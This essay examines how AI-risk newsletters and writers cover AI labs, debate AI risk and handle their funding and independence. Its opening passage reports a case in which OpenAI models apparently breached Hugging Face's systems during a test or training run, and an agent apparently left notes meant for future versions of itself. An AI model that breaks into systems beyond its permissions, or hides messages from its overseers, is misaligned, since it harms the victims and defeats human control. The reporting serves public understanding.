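Reporters gathered the first reactions. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, who strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. It also noted that Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Forlini's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Fortune, 2026) covered the growing pressure on the company to explain itself. Five days later, Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* contrasted the two companies' disclosures and listed what remained unknown.

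Reporters also found things that neither company had published. Platformer quoted a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent had left notes apparently meant for future versions of itself. Reuters cited three people familiar with the matter and could not establish whether the notes were connected to the attack. No one could have found the notes through close reading, because at that point only people inside the company and those they had told knew about them.

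The day after OpenAI's admission, Willison (2026) explained the incident relying entirely on three public documents, including Hugging Face's disclosure and a research paper from May about the test. When OpenAI later published a timeline, Willison noticed that it began with a "training run", although earlier accounts had described a test of a finished model. The difference matters because training reinforces whatever behaviour earns a reward, and Willison suspected that this was the key to what had gone wrong. Willison is not a rationalist-adjacent writer, so careful reading of company documents is not unique to that group.

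Alexander and Mowshowitz contributed more interpretation than new facts. Alexander used the incident to test the steps of the AI risk argument, and Mowshowitz kept returning to it in his weekly issues. Fortune's readers learned how little OpenAI had disclosed, and the two writers explained to theirs why the episode might bear on human control of AI. But both depended on what companies, outside investigators and reporters had made public, so they had little to examine while OpenAI's explanation consisted of seven bullet points.

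### When labs reply and writers err

Labs respond to these critics, usually on X. When Janus criticised Anthropic over the welfare findings, Chris Olah, a researcher at the company, replied that Opus 4.7 had raised an abstract worry about training, not a complaint about anything Anthropic was doing. He wrote that the company might clarify the card and that its welfare team planned to investigate. Mowshowitz included the exchange in his welfare post and also reported the company's side of the disputed passage.

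A second reply was about "adaptive thinking", a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason before it answers. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, complained that it gave non-technical questions too little thought. Sean Strong, a product manager at Anthropic, answered that staff were working on it, and Mowshowitz later noted that the model seemed to be thinking more. In both cases the company was replying to someone other than Mowshowitz, who then relayed the reply to his readers.

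The closest thing to a correction after one of Mowshowitz's own posts came on 2 April, the day after he accused Anthropic of breaking its promises. Anthropic issued version 3.1 of its policy, saying that "readers" had noticed two unclear passages. One change clarified that the company could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. Anthropic did not name the readers, and it had published version 3.0 five weeks earlier, so the timing is poor evidence that he had any influence. Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports. He had called the trust a missed opportunity, but many other people had also followed the policy closely.

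In the welfare post, Mowshowitz admits that an earlier draft sounded too confident and that he had misunderstood a figure for some time. Anthropic had reported that its models endorsed 100% of the principles in their constitution, the document that sets out how they should behave, and he had found this suspiciously high. He later realised that the figure came from sorting each answer into yes or no, and that average agreement was only 58%.

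Other errors got through. In his summary of the alignment findings, Mowshowitz describes Opus 4.7 as broadly similar to Opus 4.7 on misuse, evidently meaning Opus 4.6. A worse error was in the main claim of the welfare post. On Substack, he wrote of Anthropic's "broadly settled" verdict, "I do not think this should be the default interpretation". On 23 April the LessWrong copy lacked the word "not", which gave the sentence the opposite meaning and made it contradict the rest of the post. Most readers would have worked out what he meant, but a copy editor would probably have caught the error.

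He does get some help before publication. He held the welfare post back for a day because he was having "good conversations" about it. Those conversations may have partly substituted for editing, but he didn't tell readers who took part or what they changed. A newspaper that asks a company about an accusation before publishing can at least report that it asked and what the company said.

### Is Mowshowitz softer on Anthropic?

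Mowshowitz's verdicts do not suggest that he treats Anthropic more gently than OpenAI, although he uses Claude every day and enjoys it. In the scaling policy post, he wrote that Anthropic had "importantly broke[n] promises", told its staff to stop using the word "commitment" and compared its conduct to Darth Vader altering a deal. A few months later, he praised OpenAI for restricting work on Astra, as its framework required. He doubts that either company's framework truly binds it.

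The charge is stronger when it concerns motives. Mowshowitz begins the welfare post by thanking Anthropic at length and suggests that the company caused the problem by accident. He writes that Anthropic, unlike other labs, almost never directly does the thing it should avoid. That may be true, but he doesn't compare it with the other labs to support the claim. On welfare, though, he focuses mostly on Anthropic because he thinks no other lab takes the subject seriously enough, and a company that publishes more also gives critics more material.

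Readers have also caught Mowshowitz accepting Anthropic's framing. In his first review, he agreed that Opus 4.7 did not advance the frontier, since Mythos was more capable. A commenter objected that the public could not use Mythos. If Anthropic compares each release with a stronger model it has kept back, it can keep selling more capable models while presenting every step as minor. The objection is good, but it matters less here because Anthropic had also judged Opus 4.7's main risks to be close to those of Opus 4.6, which was already on sale.

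His posts on the two companies are hard to compare directly, because he was judging Anthropic for dropping a commitment and OpenAI for keeping one. A fairer test would be how he reacts when OpenAI drops a similar commitment and gives a similar reason, and whether he is as ready to assume its staff meant well.

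## How they report disagreement about AI risk

Most readers of these newsletters learn about a dispute over AI risk from someone taking part in it. Alexander co-wrote one of the two papers in the best-known argument about AI's future, and Mowshowitz has disputed Cowen's views on AI for years. How far to trust a writer's account depends on what the writer is trying to do in that post.

### Messengers, advocates and judges

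A messenger sets out both sides without choosing, and does this well if supporters of each side would accept the summary of their own view. Cowen wrote such a column about Covid in March 2020, describing "growthers", who extrapolated from rising case numbers, and "base-raters", who trusted that the world rarely changes quickly. He said he did not know which side was wiser, although he was growing more concerned. Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think people who play down AI risk are repeating the base-raters' mistake, but they still cite the column as a fair account of both camps.

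An advocate argues for one side and mentions the opponent's reasons only to answer them. The test is whether any of those reasons goes unanswered. In September 2026 Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined and argued that AI's dangers are real but that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed that live debates are a bad way to find the truth, but said that finding it had not been his purpose. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI was "dishonorable". His letter was plainly not a neutral account. Pinker published a long essay of his own in November.

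A judge states both sides and then rules. The post should contain enough for a reader to reach the opposite verdict. Mowshowitz (2026) uses a helpful layout in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, putting the speaker's points in bullets and his own comments in indented lines beneath them. Readers who skip the indented lines get something close to a messenger's account, though Mowshowitz omits some points and readers cannot see which.

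One writer can take all three roles in a month, so each post needs its own test.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

Two weeks after *AI 2027* appeared, the Knight Institute published *AI as Normal Technology* by Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there. The timing was a coincidence, but readers soon treated the two works as rivals.

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects over decades. They separate four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use them, and society reorganises around them. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so faster invention need not lead to faster change in society. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners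 redesigned their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

They also think people can keep control of AI through auditing and monitoring without first solving alignment. They therefore argue that governments should build up society's defences and avoid drastic restrictions, which would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

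The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of these claims. Its main argument about speed is that the most aggressive users set the pace. A hospital may take years to buy an AI tool for detecting sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. AI labs can adopt their own models immediately, and if those models speed up AI research, the resulting systems could help remove the other obstacles. On control, the reply compares a superintelligent opponent to a national spy agency, against which the precautions that stop ordinary criminals are inadequate and the only good defence is to avoid becoming a target.

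The reply is careful advocacy. It quotes long passages of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay before answering them. They give no date for more radical change, so the reply supplies 50 to 100 years and labels it a guess. It calls them perhaps "75% allies", but also accuses them of attacking a strawman by suggesting that safety groups want to ban open-source AI and leave corporate AI alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that Alexander's response "mostly talks past us". They had predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander quoted the prediction accurately, but objected that evolution had no reason to make humans perfect forecasters. His objection missed their premise that human ability depends on tools, including AI, and not on biology, so better AI would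 also make the human teams better.

They conceded that they should have explained why they barely discussed AI that improves itself, an omission that had surprised Alexander. They think the limits lie outside the system, in testing, regulation and habit, so a better design cannot remove them. They declined to answer point by point, which left the argument about aggressive users largely unresolved. Their figure for doctors was much lower than Alexander's. In a 2024 survey, about 12% reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Someone who read only one side would get a very different impression of how far AI had spread in medicine.

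The two camps described their disagreement better when they worked together. At a workshop in July 2025, people from both camps looked for two days for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. In November, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) listed eleven points of agreement. The co-authors included Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen from *AI 2027*, and the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do virtually everything the best people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived within a decade. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems and that a secret burst of self-improvement would be dangerous.

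The statement is equally clear about what still divides them. Kapoor and Narayanan think that AI this capable would need long experience of the real world, which would slow its development, while *AI 2027* predicts that automated research will produce it quickly. Each side approved the description of its own view, which is the strongest evidence in the exchange that anyone stated an opponent's position fairly. Alexander did not co-write the statement.

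All five forecasters expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In mathematics, that expectation proved wrong within a year, when an AI system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours.

### Mowshowitz and Cowen

*Tyler Cowen on the existential risk of AI* (2023) reproduces a December 2022 talk in which Cowen asked how the fear that AI might "pulp us into paperclips" had become entangled with charity work on malaria. In March 2023 he argued on Marginal Revolution that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of such a large change, so any specific prediction of doom deserves little weight. After many AI executives signed a one-sentence warning about extinction later that year, Cowen suggested in *What the AI ‘extinction’ warning gets wrong* that the warning was a publicity stunt that would produce more backlash than agreement.

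Mowshowitz draws the opposite conclusion from uncertainty. He thinks that if nobody knows what machines smarter than people will do, nobody has grounds to assume they will be safe. Alexander named the supposed mistake of inferring safety from uncertainty the "safe uncertainty fallacy". The name is a little unfair to Cowen, who distrusts detailed predictions but does not claim that everything will be fine. Mowshowitz described Cowen's position more accurately when he told a puzzled reader that the argument counts against any *particular* risk. That version is harder to refute, but it still doesn't explain why building the machines should be the default.

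In *The Dial of Progress* (2023), Mowshowitz extended his criticism of Cowen's rhetoric. He proposed that some people think every public argument turns a single dial toward either progress or stagnation. Someone who believes this will defend AI even with weak arguments, because conceding a good objection would also help the opponents of housing and nuclear power. Mowshowitz shares Cowen's enthusiasm for both, so he meant this partly as a charitable explanation of why an intelligent person would argue badly.

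Mowshowitz's account is still a claim about Cowen's motives, and Cowen would find it hard to disprove. Readers who accept it have a reason to discount whatever Cowen says next. By the judge's test, Mowshowitz does better when he quotes Cowen and answers him line by line than when he explains why Cowen thinks as he does. Cowen links to Mowshowitz's work, which suggests that he respects it but is no evidence that he accepts this account of his reasoning.

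Aschenbrenner also set himself up as a judge in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*. He described two loud camps, "Shut it all down" and "Just go for it", and recommended a crash programme of alignment research modelled on the American effort to produce Covid vaccines. His description reduced both camps to slogans, so readers could not use it to argue for either one, and his own position looked like the only sensible one.

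### Whether to pause

In late 2026, people who accept the AI risk argument mainly disagree about what to do. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). In a sequel on 30 November, he still rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

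In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) answered Amodei the next day for the AI Futures Project, which had already called for a pause and an international agreement. He argued that pausing as soon as possible would buy time and show China that the United States is serious. If talks fail and China races ahead, he argued, American companies should resume as slowly as they can without losing. Lifland quoted Amodei's objection to pausing in full. He also attributed to Amodei the belief that a slowdown in one country would be enough, but warned that Amodei never explicitly says so.

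Ball has long argued against acting early. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. He thought legislators should regulate what people do with AI, not the models themselves, and that a law written before anyone understood the technology would lock in mistaken guesses. Mowshowitz supported the bill.

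In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) discussed whether AI is normal. He agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan that it would affect jobs slowly, but thought its dangers justified "extraordinary" regulation. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter they named after their essay, Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that Thompson had not defined "extraordinary", and they published a definition that he could then object to. In their sense, a measure is more extraordinary the more it acts on harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who did not cause them and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. They argued that controls on nuclear weapons work, at great cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, whereas the techniques for building AI are widely known.

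The rationalist community is divided too. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) complained on LessWrong that people she knew worried too much about overregulation. She thought the harm from overregulation was tiny compared with the harm from doing too little, and that a society that stopped AI was unlikely to forget to restart it. Later that month, wolajacy (2026) took nearly the opposite view in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, arguing that AI progress depends on a wave of investment that would not easily return, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Grace does not name the people she disagrees with, so readers cannot check whether those people would accept her account of their views.

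Mowshowitz also criticises people who want to slow AI down. He subtitled *AI #156 Part 2*, from February 2026, "Errors in Rhetoric". One reader found it strange that he was diplomatic towards people he believes are risking everyone's life but scornful of populists for reasoning badly. The reader added that the populists were afraid of losing their own jobs, while Mowshowitz thought every job was at risk. The reader was right about the difference in tone, though willingness to criticise one's own side is a good sign in a judge. Other regular readers disagreed in the comments about whether Mowshowitz himself supported a pause. One recalled that he wanted governments to be *able* to pause quickly but did not want an immediate halt.

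### Patel's interviews and his change of mind

In his interviews, Patel usually conveys other people's views by letting guests explain their reasoning at length. In November 2026 he also advocated his own view, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He wrote that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away, but that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

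His main reason was AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, but by the autumn of 2026 AI was solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel replies that AI research needs these abilities less than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand, while AI companies mostly want methods that work, which persistent trial and error can find. He also cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, compared with under 1% in February.

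Patel quotes Ord's objection directly. He also discloses that Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, worked with him on much of the essay. Eleven days later, Patel (2026) opened *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* with a reader's question about whether he had a real job in which he used AI every day. Patel answered that he had spent a year and a half arguing that models are less useful because they can't learn on the job. His new claim was narrower and concerned AI research.

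Other sceptics object to that narrower claim. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, wrote that people who expect a long wait often accept that AI will automate AI research. They doubt that this would quickly produce a system better than experts at everything, because the system would still need data from other fields. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up is not evidence about whether that would happen quickly. Forecasters who use the finding to rebut these sceptics are responding to a position that many of the sceptics do not hold.

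In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published on 27 November, Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel opened by saying that Kokotajlo believed AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying he thought people would probably lose control to misaligned AI *unless* companies slowed down substantially, but did not think everyone would probably be dead by then. Patel had dropped the condition and turned a loss of control into extinction, although he knew Kokotajlo's work well and had interviewed him before. The correction took a minute in conversation and remains in the transcript. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer moderated conversations to exchanges of essays for much the same reason.

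Patel had expected a debate, but his guests agreed on much, including that the United States should stop antagonising China if it might need a treaty. They disagreed most about whether AI could speed up its own research enormously without more computing power. Their estimates appear below with those of Mowshowitz and of Christiano, the alignment researcher Patel had interviewed earlier that month.

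| Person | Estimate | On pausing |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Over 50% for AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 | His group wants a pause as soon as possible |
| Christiano | One in three for AI able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down | Pause work on better algorithms until safety catches up |
| Mowshowitz | Somewhat under 50% for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | "We need more time" |
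| Erdil | About 20% for the event Kokotajlo puts above 50%; median of 2040 for full automation | Too early |

Only Kokotajlo and Erdil are estimating the same event. Mowshowitz warned readers about this problem in his post on the new forecasts, listing six things that "timelines" can mean, from a system's first appearance to everyone's death. He judged that the AI Futures Project had moved in the right direction but that some people were overreacting, and he gave his own, lower figure for 2027. This meets the test for a judge because readers can see how far he departs from the forecast and can disagree with him.

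### Harms outside the debate

Some critics reject the terms of all three disputes. When an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and three co-authors replied that it distracted from harm AI companies were already doing, including exploiting workers and concentrating power in a few hands. Others object to how the press divides the field. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, told NPR's audience that the argument has many sides, not two. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell responded to the constant pairing of *AI 2027* with "AI as Normal Technology" by offering a social science approach instead. Noah Smith, an economics blogger whom rationalists list as adjacent, made a similar complaint in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). He reported that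 almost every discussion of AI safety he heard in San Francisco was about AI improving itself, and he doubted that this was the right subject.

Alexander's version of the objection would not satisfy Gebru. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) considers the theory that companies talk about extinction to keep "plagiarism and water use" out of the newspapers. He answers that independent experts are just as worried. In a 2024 survey he cites of 1,580 AI researchers, over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The survey is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but a sincere fear can still draw attention away from other subjects. Plagiarism and water use are also easier to dismiss than labour conditions, surveillance or concentrated power.

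The AI Futures Project gave a better answer in its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, arguing that major conferences feature at least ten times as much research on problems such as bias and fairness as on catastrophic misalignment. Microsoft alone reported over 400 people working on responsible AI, compared with perhaps 125 alignment researchers at all companies. The estimate of 125 is rough, since it assumes that a 2022 projection of 500 researchers came true and that a quarter of them worked for companies. The project also said that most American AI bills concerned familiar harms, and that no law against catastrophic misalignment had yet passed.

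These figures are fair evidence against the view that concern about extinction dominates research or lawmaking, but they do not show that the newsletters cover other harms much. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor listed job losses, worsening labour conditions, mass surveillance and concentration of power among AI's serious risks, but none of the eleven points in the joint statement addresses these risks.

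## What independence means: money, jobs and friendships

Some critics say these writers discuss extinction so much because rich donors pay for it. Calling the writers independent doesn't answer this criticism, because the word can refer to who pays a writer, who can change the text, or whom the writer knows and may one day work for. A writer can be independent in one of these ways but not in another. Clark needs no donor to publish Import AI, but he co-founded one of the companies it covers. Transformer's reporters may not own shares in the companies they cover, but one foundation supplies most of their funding.

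### Who pays

Don't Worry About the Vase is free to read. Mowshowitz says paid subscriptions are "encouraged, but they're not functional", meaning they unlock nothing, and asks people to pay only if they want to give him money and can afford it. No foundation controls this income, but it comes from people who like what he already writes, so he might lose some of it if he changed his mind about AI.

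He also works as a consultant for $1,000 an hour, or $500 for non-commercial projects that he thinks clearly do good, and clients can use the time to commission a post. He can usually write one in three hours when he already knows what he wants to say, so it would cost $3,000, or $1,500 at the lower rate. He names no clients or large donors on his information page and doesn't explain there whether he labels commissioned posts, so readers cannot tell from the page whether a company he reviews has ever bought his time. In *Substack and Other Blog Recommendations*, he discloses that a gift subscription substantially raises the chance that he will read, discuss or recommend a publication.

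In the same post he calls Cowen's past support, including the Emergent Ventures grant programme, "invaluable", but in the next paragraph he accuses Cowen of putting a "rhetorical thumb on the scale" when writing about AI. The money evidently did not make him agree with Cowen, though a grant already received gives the donor less power over a writer than one due for renewal.

Transformer depends on donors. It is a project of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that also pays for reporters at other news organisations. According to Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public database of AI safety grants, lists $26 million for Tarbell from 11 funders since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave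 89% of this, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype, gave 8%.

The Tarbell Center refuses anonymous donations above $10,000. In September 2026 it also returned $28,650 it had raised through Manifund, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who had pleaded guilty to fraud in the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The Tarbell Center said it would no longer accept funding through the site. The returned sum was about 0.1% of its recorded grants, while Coefficient Giving provided eight-ninths of its money.

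Alexander earns money from subscriptions to Astral Codex Ten. He is a co-author of *AI 2027*, the best-known AI scenario, which he rewrote as a volunteer. He also helped to fund Tarbell, which publishes a newsroom that covers AI risk. civictech.guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists his programme, ACX Grants, among Tarbell's funders in 2024. The grant was probably small, since ACX Grants isn't among the eight largest funders in Manifund's list, and the eighth gave $7,500.

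### Who can change the text

No owner or editor can order Mowshowitz to change a post, but the people he writes about have more say than they would at a newspaper. He lets sources declare a remark off the record after making it, and he tries to honour people's requests not to be mentioned at all. He also takes care not to reveal confidential information through what he leaves out, so readers can't tell when he knows more than he writes. He has signed confidentiality agreements, but says none of them stops him from admitting it exists.

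Transformer gives its sources less control. Its reporters don't let sources approve their own quotations, and can refuse if a source asks afterwards to go off the record. They do ask for a response before publishing criticism. Funders take no part in choosing or reviewing stories, according to Transformer's standards, and reporters disclose the relationship when they write about a funder. On paper, Transformer therefore protects its text from outsiders better than the blogger does, even though it has a dominant funder and the blogger doesn't.

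A funder can influence coverage without editing it, by choosing an outlet that already shares its outlook. Transformer says openly that there is a "non-negligible chance" that society is close to building AI that would radically reshape it, and that such AI could endanger whole societies. In an April 2026 job advertisement, it sought someone who would "take the possibility of transformative AI seriously", so a journalist who thought the idea was nonsense would be unlikely to apply.

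Clark has different reasons for caution. In August 2026 Anthropic, which he co-founded, was preparing to sell shares to the public, so he has legal and commercial reasons to leave things out of his newsletter, even if no colleague reads the drafts. Readers know where he works and can allow for it when he writes about regulation or a rival's model, but they cannot do that for any subject he decides to avoid.

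### Friends and future employers

Friendships are the hardest ties to trace. If a Transformer reporter's spouse works for an AI company, the reporter may not cover that company directly, and articles about its competitors must mention the marriage. Transformer's standards require disclosure only for romantic and financial relationships: "a friendship, for instance, will not be disclosed." The rationalist community is small, its members live and work together, and many have jobs at the labs or at organisations that criticise the labs, so disclosing friendships may make sense there even though most newsrooms would find it absurd.

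In *AI Journalist*, a page of ground rules and disclosures for sources, Bye promises not to report what people say at a "house dinner" without talking to them first. Bye also offers coaching and keeps those conversations confidential. The rules are considerate, and sources probably speak more freely because of them. A reporter who needed an introduction to the same people would have made no such promises but would hear much less.

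The prospect of a job can affect a writer's independence. Karnofsky wrote Cold Takes while helping to run Open Philanthropy and later went to Anthropic, and Ball has moved to OpenAI. Anyone who writes well about AI policy can reasonably imagine a similar offer, probably for much more than a newsletter pays. That could make a writer gentler towards a possible employer, or keener to impress it with hard questions. Disclosure rules cover present employers and past grants, but not jobs a writer hopes to get.

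### The charge of an influence campaign

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who writes the newsletter AI Panic, has mapped hundreds of organisations that warn about existential risk from AI. She traces much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin (co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum) and Sam Bankman-Fried (the convicted founder of FTX). By her count, they have given more than $1 billion, and she concludes that the movement is "top down" rather than grassroots.

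In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately suggested that some safety advocates were acting in their own interest or for hidden billionaires, Zeff reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (2025). The next month, Sacks cited Weiss-Blatt's research and blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI, Roytburg reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (2025).

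The accusation spread in 2026. In May the New York Post alleged that effective altruism had "embedded" more than 80 journalists in large newsrooms (the article appears on a blog as Awesome Capital, *Cult-like Effective Altruism spreads message with 80 journalists*, 2026). In September an Anthropic employee's widely read resignation set off many more accusations. The AI entrepreneur Ben Goertzel accused the employee of following an effective altruist script for manipulating the media (*Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, 2026). Crozier extended the charge to Anthropic itself (*Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, 2026). The Trump administration also attacked effective altruism, and critics called its attacks a distraction from growing public concern about AI (Forlini, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's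 AI villain*, 2026).

The clearest criticism of shared funding comes from the pseudonymous writer amuseonx, who argued in *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It* that when the same few funders support a newsroom, a congressional office and the think tank that both quote, the public hears "one voice speaking through three microphones". For this to apply to the newsletters, their writers would need to share funders, deliver the same message and hide their ties.

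### Do they share funders?

Many of the organisations do. In a comment on *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, someone who worked at Open Philanthropy confirmed that the organisation had spent nearly half a billion dollars on AI over eight years. Tarbell gets 97% of its recorded money from two of the donors Weiss-Blatt names, so Transformer belongs on her map.

The personal newsletters fit this pattern much less well. Mowshowitz's best-documented patron is Cowen, who dismisses AI risk. Readers pay Alexander, who gives money to others. Clark's wealth depends on an AI company. Some of these writers may have received money from the same donors for other work, but their newsletters would survive if Moskovitz stopped giving, whereas Transformer probably would not, at least at its present size.

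The donors' financial interests are also less clear than critics suggest. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, from a partisan newsletter, presents Moskovitz as a large shareholder in Anthropic who would profit from rules that keep competitors out. But a slowdown in AI development could also make shares in AI companies fall. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Coefficient Giving's next wave of funding depends on two AI companies selling shares to the public. Someone who wanted only to protect that funding would have good reason not to warn that AI could cause extinction.

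It is also not unusual for donors with an interest in technology to pay for news. Harvard's Future of Media's *Index of Emerging Nonprofit Media and Donors* (2021) names Facebook's and Google's journalism programmes among the top donors of one small outlet in Appalachia. In September 2026 OpenAI added $5 million in cash and $5 million in product credits to a fellowship programme for newsrooms (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). A week later Tarbell pledged $10 million for AI coverage by the end of 2027 (Tani, 2026, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*). The new fund's first grant, $480,000, goes to an NPR podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and Tarbell is separately giving NPR $250,000 for reporting on AI and power (Editor and Publisher, *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*).

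### Do they deliver one message?

These writers agree that AI could soon become extremely powerful and dangerous, but on little else. They disagree about whether to pause AI development, when such AI might arrive and which laws to pass. Ball and Mowshowitz took opposite sides on California's SB 1047.

Some also criticise the movement they are said to speak for. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an essay in Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, portrays the safety community as out of touch with popular anger at AI companies and its protests as too hedged to draw a crowd. In a November 2025 guide for donors, Mowshowitz credited Tarbell with some good work but was "not sure this is a place we need to do more investment", a doubt that a disciplined campaign would be unlikely to publish.

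The premise is older than most of the money. Yudkowsky, Hanson and their readers were arguing about it years before Tarbell received its first recorded grant in 2022. But donors can draw much more attention to an existing belief by paying people to work on it full time and helping them get jobs in newsrooms, and $1 billion has surely had that effect. This supports a milder version of the charge, that AI risk has more trained advocates than it would if the people worried about it had to find their own funding.

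Sacks went further and claimed that the money had changed public opinion. He pointed to a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in press freedom, economic growth and much else, so the gap can't show what the donations did. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a Substack newsletter on effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs. Those worries differ from the fear of extinction that the donations were supposedly meant to spread.

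### Do they hide their ties?

Grant funding is mostly disclosed. Transformer names its main funder and links to a full list of Tarbell's funders. NBC disclosed that Tarbell paid the salary of a fellow in its newsroom and that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, partly funded Tarbell. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* mentions this disclosure while attacking the fellowship. Critics quoted in Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* objected to the arrangement itself, which they saw as free labour in return for favourable treatment of one ideology. Even amuseonx describes the funding network as "admitted and documented".

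Other ties get less attention. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* reasonably asks reporters to tell readers when their sources come from the rationalist or effective altruist communities. Someone who sees three experts quoted in one article may assume they are strangers who reached the same conclusion separately, when they may have shared a house. Readers lack similar information about Mowshowitz's consulting clients and friendships at Transformer. None of these ties shows that there is a campaign, but readers need to know about them to judge how independent two opinions are.

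Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, tried to use such ties to prove there was a plan. In July 2026 about 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter calling for a slowdown in automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it. Wang linked Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, to effective altruism through an account on the movement's forum, a 2016 conference talk and a job at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund. But Hedley was a director at Longview from 2024 to 2025, after FTX had collapsed in 2022.

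The other leader, Steven Adler, had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute. Wang calls its founder, Jason Crawford, a "fellow effective altruist", but Mowshowitz classes Crawford's blog under progress studies, a movement that celebrates technological growth. Connections this loose could link almost anyone in San Francisco who works on AI. The letter named its organisers. Wang needed evidence that they had concealed something, such as instructions or payments, and jobs and forum accounts aren't evidence of that.

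Open political spending is easier to establish. In *AI safety money floods into political races* (October 2026), Curi reported on donations to that autumn's campaigns. Those donations are organised influence, but they don't show who pays for a newsletter.

### Who was behind the backlash?

In the most detailed reply, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston turned the accusation back on the accusers. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts attacking people who warn about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including the claims that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left" and that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. All nine were circulating before the resignation in September and rose sharply after it.

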